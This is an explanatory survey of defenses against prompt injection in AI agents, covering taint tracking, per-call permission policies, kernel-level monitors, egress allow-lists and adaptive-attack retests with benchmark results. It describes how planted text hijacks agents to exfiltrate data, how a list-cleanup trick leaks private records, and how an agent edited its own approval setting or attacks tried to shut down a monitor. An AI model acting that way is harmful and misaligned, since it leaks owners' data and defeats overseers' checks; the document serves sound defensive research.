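| Basic | 84% | 42% | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |

The checks stopped the attacks with either planner. Hiding text in variables mainly restored some of the usefulness that the checks removed. In the Slack environment, the basic planner completed 93 percent of tasks without the checks and 20 percent with them, while FIDES completed 48 percent with them. The basic planner kept its score on travel tasks, because the travel policies let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as they didn't send out private data. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES went from 41 to 68 percent on travel tasks and completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner overall.

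AgentDojo's own scoring code recorded three successful attacks on FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected the logs and discounted all three, because the code sometimes counted calls the policy had blocked or messages it allowed. Their labels also suited the test unusually well, since they marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack targeted. The resulting count of zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right. They also tested a version without the restricted yes-or-no answers, because few AgentDojo tasks need them, so the results do not show how well that feature works.

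Many of the remaining failures were intended. Costa and colleagues found that 44 percent of the banking tasks depend on data the agent has to read first, compared with 5 percent of the workspace tasks. In several banking tasks, the agent has to open a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment even if the file is genuine.

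### Why labels spread

In ordinary software, a taint tracker can follow each calculation. If a program adds a price and a tax, the total depends only on those two numbers. With a language model, outside software can't determine which parts of the context affected the output, so the only label certain to be strict enough is the combination of all the labels in the context.

As an agent works, this rule marks more and more of its data as untrusted and allows fewer people to read it. Researchers call this label creep, over-tainting or label explosion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels are no longer useful. The paper also notes that designers have no obvious unit to label. Traditional systems label variables, files or whole processes, but a single passage in a model's context may mix information from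 several sources.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, sorts the remedies into three groups. The first, which includes designs like FIDES, replaces data with variables. This preserves the guarantee but hides the data from the planning model. The second runs the model several times with different parts of its context, and the third asks a model to judge what influenced what. Running the model repeatedly is expensive. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier method by Siddiqui and colleagues needs 16 to 64 extra model calls with a typical set of labels.

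*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes softer labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. A policy could then ignore a source with very little influence. But someone would have to choose the cutoff, and an attacker may need to influence only one short value, such as an account number.

### Guessing what influenced a call

Software can only estimate which text influences an agent's next action, so RTBAS, built by Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is designed to keep wrong estimates from causing harm. Before each tool call, a screener program predicts which passages in the agent's history matter for the next step. RTBAS combines the labels of those passages and redacts everything whose label is stricter than the combined one. The model then chooses its tool call based on the remaining text. If the combined label breaks the policy for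 that tool, RTBAS asks the owner to confirm the call.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history and lists the relevant passages. The other runs a small open-weight model on the same text, measures how much attention the model gives each passage, and passes the measurements to a trained classifier.

The redaction separates RTBAS from a system that simply trusts a model's judgment. If the screener wrongly ignores an untrusted email, RTBAS redacts it, and the agent may lack something it needs. Wrongly including the email makes the call untrusted, so RTBAS asks the owner for approval unnecessarily. Planted text might fool the screener into including it, but then the call also needs the owner's approval. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that relying on a model's judgment exposes the agent to injected content again. For RTBAS, this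 objection applies mostly to the approval step, where a tired owner may approve a call that planted text produced.

On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One workspace attack escaped the tracking because the planted text was in content attributed to the user, which was labeled as trusted. Without attacks, the agent lost 10 percent of its utility with the language-model screener and 7.4 percent with the attention screener. The loss was far larger in Slack, where many tasks involve reading a website and acting on it. The two versions completed only 22 and 33 percent of tasks there. RTBAS skipped suspicious calls in this test instead of asking anyone, so the results don't measure how often an owner would approve a bad one.

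Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping to test for privacy leaks. Asking for confirmation before every call was unnecessary in 30 percent of the tasks. The language-model screener reduced that to 8 percent, and the attention-based screener reduced it to 16 percent. On banking tasks, however, the language-model screener raised the average time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and more than doubled the number of tokens.

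### Decisions that reveal data without copying it

Labels on data catch explicit flows, in which the agent copies, summarizes or translates information into a message. In an implicit flow, the information affects a decision, and someone who sees the decision can infer something about the information. Suppose an agent declines meeting requests only when its owner has a medical appointment. The reply contains nothing from the calendar, but a sender who knows the rule learns about the appointment. Each such decision reveals at most one bit, but an observer can combine many of them.

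Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Under this property, if two sets of data differ only in their secrets, applying the same sequence of actions to both must produce identical publicly visible results. Explicit secrecy does not cover what the agent's choice of actions reveals, so someone who can watch the tool calls may still infer a limited amount about the secrets.

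Non-interference, a stronger property, would also cover those inferences, but an agent that satisfied it could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects after reading something private. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive for practical use, and note that tracking systems for phones and web browsers have made the same compromise.

An attacker who designs the decision can make the gap larger than a few bits. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied outsiders who talk to someone's agent and try to extract private records. In one attack, the outsider supplied a list that mixed true and invented statements about a person and asked the agent to clean it up. The agent deleted the invented entries without writing any private text itself, and the remaining entries showed the outsider which statements were true.

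A detailed prompt told the agent to verify identities and obtain consent whenever someone requested information. This safeguard failed because the agent did not recognize the clean-up as a request for information, so it never began the check. The attack exposed 76 percent of the sensitive items. Another attack, which presented the disclosure as shared work, exposed 52 percent, and a third, which split the request and the disclosure between two channels, exposed 44 percent.

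### Letting a separate model release data

FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues' defense, uses ordinary software rather than the agent to decide when an action needs checking. It labels private records by owner, tracks which ones the agent has read, and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the agent has read private records and the recipient is unknown, the software sends the records and the proposed output to a separate language model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". In the list example, this model could compare the surviving entries with the real records. It never receives the outsider's conversation with the agent, so a persuasive story cannot reach it directly.

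Declassification means deliberately relaxing a confidentiality label. Shim and colleagues tested how much FlowSeal depends on declassification by replacing the separate model with a fixed answer. The leak rates in the table are for the attack that presented disclosure as shared work.

| Response when tainted output is going to an unknown recipient | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
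|---|---|---|
| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Ask the separate model | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Strict labels made the agent useless, partly because every recipient in the test was unknown and the simulated owners ignored requests for permission. Having a model decide whether data could be released restored most of the utility, and leaks in the other two attacks fell to 2.3 and 2.2 percent. But FlowSeal's proof holds only if that model never wrongly outputs "safe". Shim and colleagues report that it can miss private information in a paraphrase and sometimes blocks harmless text that only mentions a record.

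FlowSeal also often withheld information it should have shared. In a further test, where the data's owner was willing to consent and disclosure was correct, FlowSeal's agent disclosed the information 33 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 87 percent for the other defenses, largely because it asked for consent less often. The tests also excluded prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues leave to other safeguards, so the results are evidence about confidentiality labels but not about whether planted text can trigger an action.

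### Reconstructing influence afterwards

Implicit flows also affect integrity. A poisoned search result may lead an agent to use a different tool, even though none of the result's wording appears in the call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool designed to identify such influence after the agent has finished.

NeuroTaint checks each sensitive action in the agent's log for traces of untrusted sources. It looks first for exact matches, including a unique marker that it adds to incoming content where possible, then for partial matches and similar meaning. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. If the model judges that it would not have, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

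It also stores labels alongside the agent's saved notes. If the agent saves a summary of an email on Monday and uses it on Thursday, the audit can still connect Thursday's action to the email, a link that an agent's memory normally loses.

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive action.

| Auditor | Real flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) |
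|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES, used as a detector | 108 | 106 |

The 106 false alarms are an example of over-tainting, because the FIDES-style detector raised an alarm whenever the agent had used an untrusted source before a sensitive tool, even if the source had no effect. NeuroTaint made finer distinctions and found 37 of the 40 flows that could be identified only by judging what the agent would have done without the untrusted source. It did worse on rewritten text, missing 10 of 85 flows, mostly when the text had been paraphrased repeatedly.

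The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because Costa and colleagues built it to prevent unsafe actions, not to explain them. Its labels track whether an outsider could have influenced an action, so for that purpose flagging a harmless case with an untrusted source is not an error. The detector also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the researchers connected it to them. As Costa and colleagues describe FIDES, once the planning model has read a poisoned search result, the whole context becomes untrusted, so the policy would block a consequential call even if the call contained no trace of the result.

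NeuroTaint can't block actions because it runs after them. It adds only about a quarter of a second per run and could help an investigator work out why an agent sent a document. If developers used it to approve actions in advance, a missed flow would let an attack succeed. At the measured rate, that would happen in 13 of 200 cases, even without attackers trying to evade detection.

### Checking the value instead of the influence

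ROPE, the defense by Ma and colleagues, avoids the question of what influenced the model. The agent may read anything and change its plan at any time. Before a tool changes something or sends data out, ROPE checks whether each sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, appears in a source that the task allows. Three kinds of source can qualify:

- the owner's own request and identity
- content from a sender or account that the owner named, if the platform has authenticated it
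- protected fields in the owner's records, such as the account numbers in a list of past payments

The acceptable source depends on the task. If the owner says "pay Alice back the amount in her email", an email from Alice's verified address should count, but for most payments no email should. A language model called the router reads the request before the agent begins and chooses a rule for which sources are acceptable for each sensitive detail. It never reads outside content, so planted text can't change the rules. Ordinary software then does all the checking by looking for the exact value in the accepted sources. It ignores everything else, so rewording the planted text around a false account number doesn't help an attacker.

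Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, the benchmark of 60 tasks that require replanning. Without a defense, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7 percent of the tasks, and static attacks succeeded 49.6 percent of the time. The researchers also replaced the router with fixed rules to see how much it contributed.

| Where sensitive values may come from | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
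|---|---|---|
| Only the owner's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| One default rule for each kind of detail | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Rules chosen for each task (ROPE) | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Anything the agent has read | 35.0% | 30.6% |

Choosing rules for each task gave almost the security of the strictest policy and the utility of the loosest. CaMeL completed none of these tasks, and DRIFT, the best of the other defenses with a low attack success rate, completed 18.3 percent. Three of ROPE's five developers also helped create AgentDyn, so a test on replanning tasks created by others would be useful. ROPE also stopped every attack in a separate set that spread the attacker's goal over several steps, because spreading out the instructions does not change where a value such as an account number came from.

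The router must be good at judging which default rules it can safely loosen. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. When they tried three cheaper models, 1.6 to 5.8 percent of attacks succeeded because those models loosened rules they should have kept. Forbidding the cheaper routers to loosen any default brought the rate back to zero, but the agent then completed only 15 to 18 percent of the tasks.

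ROPE's guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of influence. Planted text can still steer the agent toward the wrong choice among acceptable values, for example by persuading it to pay a real past payee who is owed nothing. The agent may correctly calculate a value that appears in no source, and a rule that requires a source will reject it. Free text, such as the body of an email, has no origin to check.

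Across all the models and both benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, 51 static attacks succeeded. In 23, the harm was in what the agent told its owner, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient the owner had chosen. In one of these, the owner asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent the colleague a phishing link from the article.

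The other seven succeeded because the owner had left a sensitive detail entirely to content that a stranger could write. The same kind of request caused most of ROPE's mistaken refusals. ROPE refused at least one call in 96 failed tasks where there was no attack, and in 83 of them the correct value appeared only in untrusted content. One owner asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE could not distinguish the electricity company's number from one an attacker had substituted, and it blocked the payment. The owner could have avoided the problem by including the account number in the request.

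## What is gained by limiting what the agent can do?

CaMeL and taint tracking both depend on knowing where a piece of text came from. A developer or owner can also reduce the harm from an attack without knowing this, by giving the agent fewer permissions. An agent that can't send anything can't send a private file to a stranger, whatever it has read. This applies the security principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. The drawback is that the agent can't use the withheld permissions for its owner either.

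### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turns least privilege into a rule about combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

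If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check should approve the agent's actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers deleting, paying and changing settings. The table applies the rule to three versions of one email assistant.

| Set-up | Properties | What planted text could still do | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only: searches and summarizes mail | A and B | Distort a summary | The agent can't reply, file or delete |
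| Draft-only: also writes replies, which the owner sends | A and B, with C only after approval | Put false or private text in a draft | The owner has to read every draft, and nothing goes out overnight |
| Full access: reads, sends and deletes without asking | A, B and C | Send out private mail, delete messages, contact other people | No convenience, but the set-up breaks the rule |

The read-only version qualifies only if it has no hidden exit, such as the images that carried data out in EchoLeak.

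Meta also describes ways to keep automatic sending. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes property A, but then it would be useless to a business that gets inquiries from strangers. Or it could send only to trusted recipients, so planted text could still trigger a message but not one to the attacker. An agent can also change its set-up partway through a session. In Meta's example, it browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Planted text from the web may still be in its prompt, but the agent can't send internal data out.

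The rule is coarse because it treats a mailbox full of newsletters the same as one full of medical records. Meta supports the rule with worked examples instead of test results, and says it does not cover false answers, spam or the agent's own mistakes. Meta also says developers should still apply least privilege within whichever two properties they keep.

### Progent: a rule for every tool call

The Rule of Two describes a whole session, but the permissions an agent needs vary from one request to the next. It needs the mail-sending tool to give Alice an update, but not to summarize unread mail. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) presents a system that sets permissions separately for each request. Each policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid one tool under certain conditions, such as a particular recipient. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the list and blocks any call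 that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message explaining the refusal, so it can try another way.

A language model writes the first policy from the owner's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything from outside. Developers, employers and owners can add permanent rules, and the model's policy can't allow anything those rules forbid.

Some tasks need more permissions as they go along. In the paper's example, the owner asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

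1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. Her list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the owner's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The new policy would allow more than the old one, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the owner's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
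4. One of the recent emails contains planted text telling the agent to forward the inbox. If the text fools the model into proposing the mail-sending tool, the change again needs approval.
5. Without that approval, Progent blocks the attempt to forward the inbox, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only when:

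A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink between approvals. Clever wording can't change the solver's result, although it might sway whoever gives the approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
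| Every update approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Every expansion refused automatically | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The headline result, a fall from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with little loss of utility, comes from the setting that approves everything. The first policy accounted for most of that fall, probably because few of AgentDojo's tasks require replanning. An owner who often makes requests like "do what Alice's email says" would depend much more on policy updates.

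On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of their tests. Both steer the agent toward a different hotel, and Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. It also doesn't check what the agent tells its owner.

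*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that malicious tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen them. The solver detects any loosening, but this helps only if the approver refuses it. Progent's developers, Shi and colleagues, tried three adaptive attacks on the update mechanism while approving every update, and attack success rose only marginally. An independent retest is a better guide to how Progent withstands attackers who know its design.

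### Enforcement below the agent

A rule about tool calls gives less control when the tool is a command shell, because one command can start a program that opens files and makes connections on its own. A sandbox limits what such a program can reach. If the owner's saved passwords are outside the sandbox, a hijacked agent can't read them from disk.

OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*. OpenClaw's documentation says this is "not a perfect security boundary" but considerably limits access to files and processes. Sophos also describes nono, a tool that limits an agent to a list of resources fixed at launch. The operating system's kernel enforces the list, and the model can't override it.

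Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, try to make such limits fit the owner's request. Their system, Argus, monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel when it opens a file or contacts another computer. It works as follows:

1. Argus records the owner's request. It accepts only text that came through a channel such as the owner's keyboard, so text from a web page can't pass as a request.
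2. A language model lists the files and sites the request names, and whether the agent may read, change, delete or contact each one. Argus discards permissions that the owner's own words don't support.
3. When the agent tries to make a connection or change files outside its working folder, Argus pauses the operation and compares it with the permissions.
4. If nothing matches, another language model judges whether the task needs the operation. Argus allows it only if that model's confidence is at least 0.7.
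5. If the answer is no, Argus stops only the program that made the attempt. The agent sees a failed command and can try another way, but after ten such interventions Argus ends the session.

Argus also tracks which programs have read passwords and other sensitive files, so that one program can't read a secret and pass it to another program to send.

The researchers built a benchmark of 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks in which agents run real shell commands. They counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked.

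| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless tasks that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The 8.1 percent for Opus 4.7 leaves out 15 attacks that first tried to shut down the monitor. Without Argus, all 15 succeeded, and including them would raise the rate to about 19 percent. No attack disabled Argus, which runs outside the agent's reach.

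Argus reduced task completion by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. On GPT-5.1, it stopped somewhat more attacks than CaMeL (61.1 versus 54.8 percent) and completed far more tasks (98.2 versus 77.0 percent). However, the benchmark consists of the kind of shell tasks Argus was built for.

Attacks failed more often when they caused unusual activity at the operating-system level. At least 73 percent of attacks that tried to run the attacker's commands or steal credentials failed on every model. Only 20 to 47 percent failed on the three models other than Opus 4.7 when text planted in files, search results or web pages led to operations that also occur in normal work.

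This is a serious limitation for an email assistant. Argus checks which computer the agent contacts, but a message to an attacker goes through the same mail service as a message to a friend. Kashyap and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover attacks that use only authorized operations, so Argus would probably let such a message through. Argus also runs only on Linux and does not cover agents that work through a browser.

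### Limits on outgoing traffic

An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs a way to receive it, so developers can restrict where the agent may send requests. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on an agent using Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers put a dummy secret in the agent's context and asked it to summarize a web page that contained planted text. The agent sent a request to their collection server in 88 percent of 480 runs without defenses. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the answer on the screen looked harmless.

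They then tried several defenses against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defense | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% |
| Markers around outside text | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of permitted domains | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 0% |

With the allow-list in place, the model still tried to send the data in every run, but the software blocked every attempt, so the protection did not depend on the model resisting the attack.

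The test was easy for an allow-list because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on it. Real attackers can send data through an allowed domain. Lan and colleagues point out that attackers can break into a legitimate site or use an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to any address. EchoLeak and ReLeak used Microsoft's own services as relays. Some allowed sites also let anyone open an account, so an agent with permission to upload files to a storage service could upload them to the attacker's folder. In Miggo's attack on Gemini, the stolen meeting details never left Google Calendar. An allow-list is therefore much stronger if it also restricts which accounts the agent can use and what it can do on each site.

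Filters that search outgoing requests for secrets can miss a secret that is split across several requests. When Lan and colleagues had the agent split the secret this way, the first request contained recognizable sensitive data in 26.3 percent of runs, down from 96.7 percent. The extra steps also made the attack less reliable, and anything at all reached the researchers in 77 percent of runs, down from 99 percent.

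Developers can also remove a route by which data can leave. If an assistant can't load images from the web, its answers are plainer, but nobody can use an image address to carry data out. Code in a sandbox with no network access can still analyze a spreadsheet without being able to send it anywhere, provided the network block holds, which it did not in ReLeak.

### Asking the owner

Many of these systems ask a person to decide when their rules don't settle a case. This works well if the questions are rare and specific and the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Progent came close to meeting these conditions. Only 6 percent of its policy updates needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed them. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow money transfers to arbitrary recipients. Their result shows that a careful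 person had enough information to decide correctly, but it is weak evidence of how a busy owner would decide.

Owners who are asked too many questions may start approving by habit, which is also a concern with CaMeL's policy checks. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way its rule can fail, and notes that approval may be disruptive or ineffective for tasks that run in the background. Lan and colleagues argue that asking about every network request would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. The concern about habitual approval is plausible, but none of these works measured how often real owners approve without reading.

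The Progent setting that approves everything gives a rough idea of how much harm habitual careless approval would do. Attacks succeeded 1.0 percent of the time in that setting, because the model seldom proposed a dangerous change. Careless approval does less damage when other checks have already removed most bad requests than when the owner's click is the only safeguard.

Even an attentive owner may approve a harmful action if the request is misleading. Lan and colleagues give the example of a request presented as "connectivity verification," which most people could not judge. The risk is greatest when the model that read the planted text also writes the explanation, because the attacker can then influence what the owner reads. It is safer for ordinary software to display the actual recipient, amount and attachment, although an owner who doesn't know a supplier's real account number still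 won't notice a false one.

The agent must also be unable to turn off the requests for approval. Kashyap and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot in which planted text led the agent to edit a settings file that controlled whether it had to ask before running commands. The agent then ran the attacker's command without asking.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has released a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode that blocks most of the ways data can leave ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

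According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also disables agent mode and Deep Research, the feature that Radware attacked in ShadowLeak. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access and changes to connected services where these conflict with its protections.

On company accounts, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and any action whose result an attacker could see. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, but warns that the app can still supply the private data an attacker wants to steal.

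ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes most of the agent's ability to change state or communicate externally (property C in Meta's rule), but leaves much of its exposure to untrusted input (A) and its access to private data (B). Text planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. The setting does not change ChatGPT's memory or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

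Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed rules rather than another AI model that an attacker could fool. Willison also pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief. OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode and that it can't guarantee that no data will leak. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had found a way around Lockdown Mode and that OpenAI had patched it.

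The protection makes the agent much less useful. Someone who wants ChatGPT to answer email and make bookings loses most of what makes it an agent, though someone who wants to discuss confidential documents with it loses little.

### Chrome's limits on sites

Google built its limits into Chrome's agent instead of offering them as a separate mode. Besides the User Alignment Critic, the separate model that checks each proposed action, Parker describes a design that restricts the agent to two lists of websites during a task: sites it may only read, and sites where it may also click and type. A component that is never exposed to web content decides which sites are relevant. If the owner asks for groceries, a malicious recipe page should not be able to send the agent to the owner's bank. The first release had only one list, of sites where the agent could both read and act.

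Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, or signs in with a saved password. The agent "will try to pause" for permission before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message, but that wording doesn't guarantee a pause.

The site limit does little against an attack that stays inside the owner's webmail, because the agent can both read a stranger's message and send a reply there. Against such an attack, the owner depends on the critic and on the confirmation before sending.

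Other browsers differ widely in how much they restrict their agents. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven products, examined whether their agents follow the rule that normally stops one website from reading another. In the least restrictive browsers, a page that hijacked the agent could use it to steal content from other sites or act on them. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and found that several other browsers met the preconditions for one.

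### Which protections are on by default

An optional safeguard protects only the people who know about it, so the table separates the controls that are on by default from those that someone has to find.

| Product | On from the start | Someone has to turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's agent | Site limits, action checker, confirmations | None of the controls described here |
| ChatGPT | Protections against leaks through web addresses, risk labels on some features | Lockdown Mode |
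| Codex | Network access stays off until the developer grants it | A list of permitted domains, when granting access |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Removal of some images and links from outside content, a code sandbox meant to have no network | Options that keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work |
| Claude Desktop extensions | Permission prompts, which the user can switch off | A sandbox is not available for the extensions |
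| OpenClaw | Unrestricted commands for a trusted owner | Container sandbox, approvals, list of permitted commands |

Owners can also gradually remove default restrictions for convenience. LayerX's calendar attack on Claude Desktop worked only if the user had switched off the prompts. Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, warns that letting Claude send email without approval could cause problems.

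By contrast, OpenClaw's owners have to add each restriction themselves. If they connect it to a mailbox without changing its default settings, the agent has all three properties in Meta's rule, and no person checks what it does.

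## Do defenses outside the model hold up against attackers who know them?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all report attack success at or near zero on AgentDojo, but mostly against static attacks. Several model-level defenses once had similar scores, but most failed when Nasr and colleagues let attackers study each defense and adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in structural defenses now rests on the same kind of evidence. Nasr and colleagues tested no structural defenses, so their results don't show whether these would also fail.

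### Why a fixed rule may be harder to beat

Rewording an email can change whether a detector flags it, but has no effect on a rule that lets money go only to accounts named in the owner's request. An attacker who knows the rule therefore has to cause harm through actions it permits. Narisetty and colleagues describe this problem as how to "drive a consequential action while respecting the policy", and consider it plausibly harder than fooling a classifier.

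The argument is stronger for some structural defenses than for others. People write CaMeL's policies, but a language model writes Progent's rules and proposes changes as the agent works. DRIFT compares tool calls with a plan based on the owner's request, but uses language models to remove planted instructions and judge departures from the plan. Planted text might influence any of these models that reads it, even though no wording can change how the software applies a finished rule.

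### An independent retest of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe Research retested Progent on AgentDojo. LaunchSafe builds security tools on the same principle, so it has an interest in a good result. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three environments with every attacker's goal and ran the whole test three times. Their adaptive attack tried to get the language model that updates Progent's policy to permit a harmful call.

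| Environment | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent, static attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defense | Tasks completed under static attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

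Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time, which is consistent with the developers' own adaptive tests. But with Progent, the agent completed about 40 percent fewer tasks and needed roughly 15 times as many model calls per task.

Surprisingly, an attack designed for Progent did worse than a generic one. Narisetty and colleagues think that text written to reassure the policy model was probably less forceful toward the agent, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. There were also only 40 Slack cases (eight tasks times five attacker goals), so the difference between 10.8 and 4.2 percent is fewer than three cases per run. The three runs had similar results, but they repeated the same cases, so they can't show how Progent would do on others.

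Workspace, with its email, calendar and files, is the environment most like a personal agent's, but its results can't show whether Progent works because no attack succeeded there even without a defense. In one run that the researchers examined, the model read a planted instruction in a calendar event and only answered the owner's question. Excluding Workspace, the average attack success rate is about 39 percent without a defense, 6 percent with Progent, and 4 percent with Progent under the adaptive attack.

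The retest used one handwritten attack template and no automated optimization. It also didn't include an attack restricted to calls that Progent already permitted, which is the main kind of attack that the argument for fixed rules doesn't rule out. The result is encouraging, but the retest was far less demanding than the tests Nasr and colleagues ran on model-level defenses.

### Attacks that improve with feedback

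*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses with five models against a more persistent attacker, in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. A language model writes the planted text and revises it over six rounds, using the number of tasks the text hijacked as feedback. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini and includes PIGuard, a detector, for comparison.

| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of static attack | Success of adaptive attack |
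|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard stopped the static attack every time but failed against more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Feedback helped attackers much less against the structural defenses, except for DRIFT. Attack success against DRIFT more than doubled on all five models, although it never exceeded 9 percent. Ma, Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model DRIFT uses to judge instructions. Adaptation helped most where a model had to judge text, which supports the argument for fixed rules.

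Some adaptive scores are lower than the static ones because the researchers counted only newly written attack text. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so Progent's 8.2 percent and ROPE's 6.4 percent are fairer estimates of the risk in this test. For Progent and DRIFT, the researchers refined the attacks against a version of the defense with a cheaper supporting model, then measured them against the version with GPT-4o, so an attacker who practiced on the GPT-4o version might do better.

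The attacker in these tests knew the general families of defense but not which one it faced, so the results are better evidence about persistent attackers than about informed ones. The researchers also left out AgentDojo's Workspace environment because the agents completed neither the owner's task nor the attacker's in about half of its cases. Several of the researchers had helped develop DRIFT or ROPE, so the tests of those two were not fully independent.

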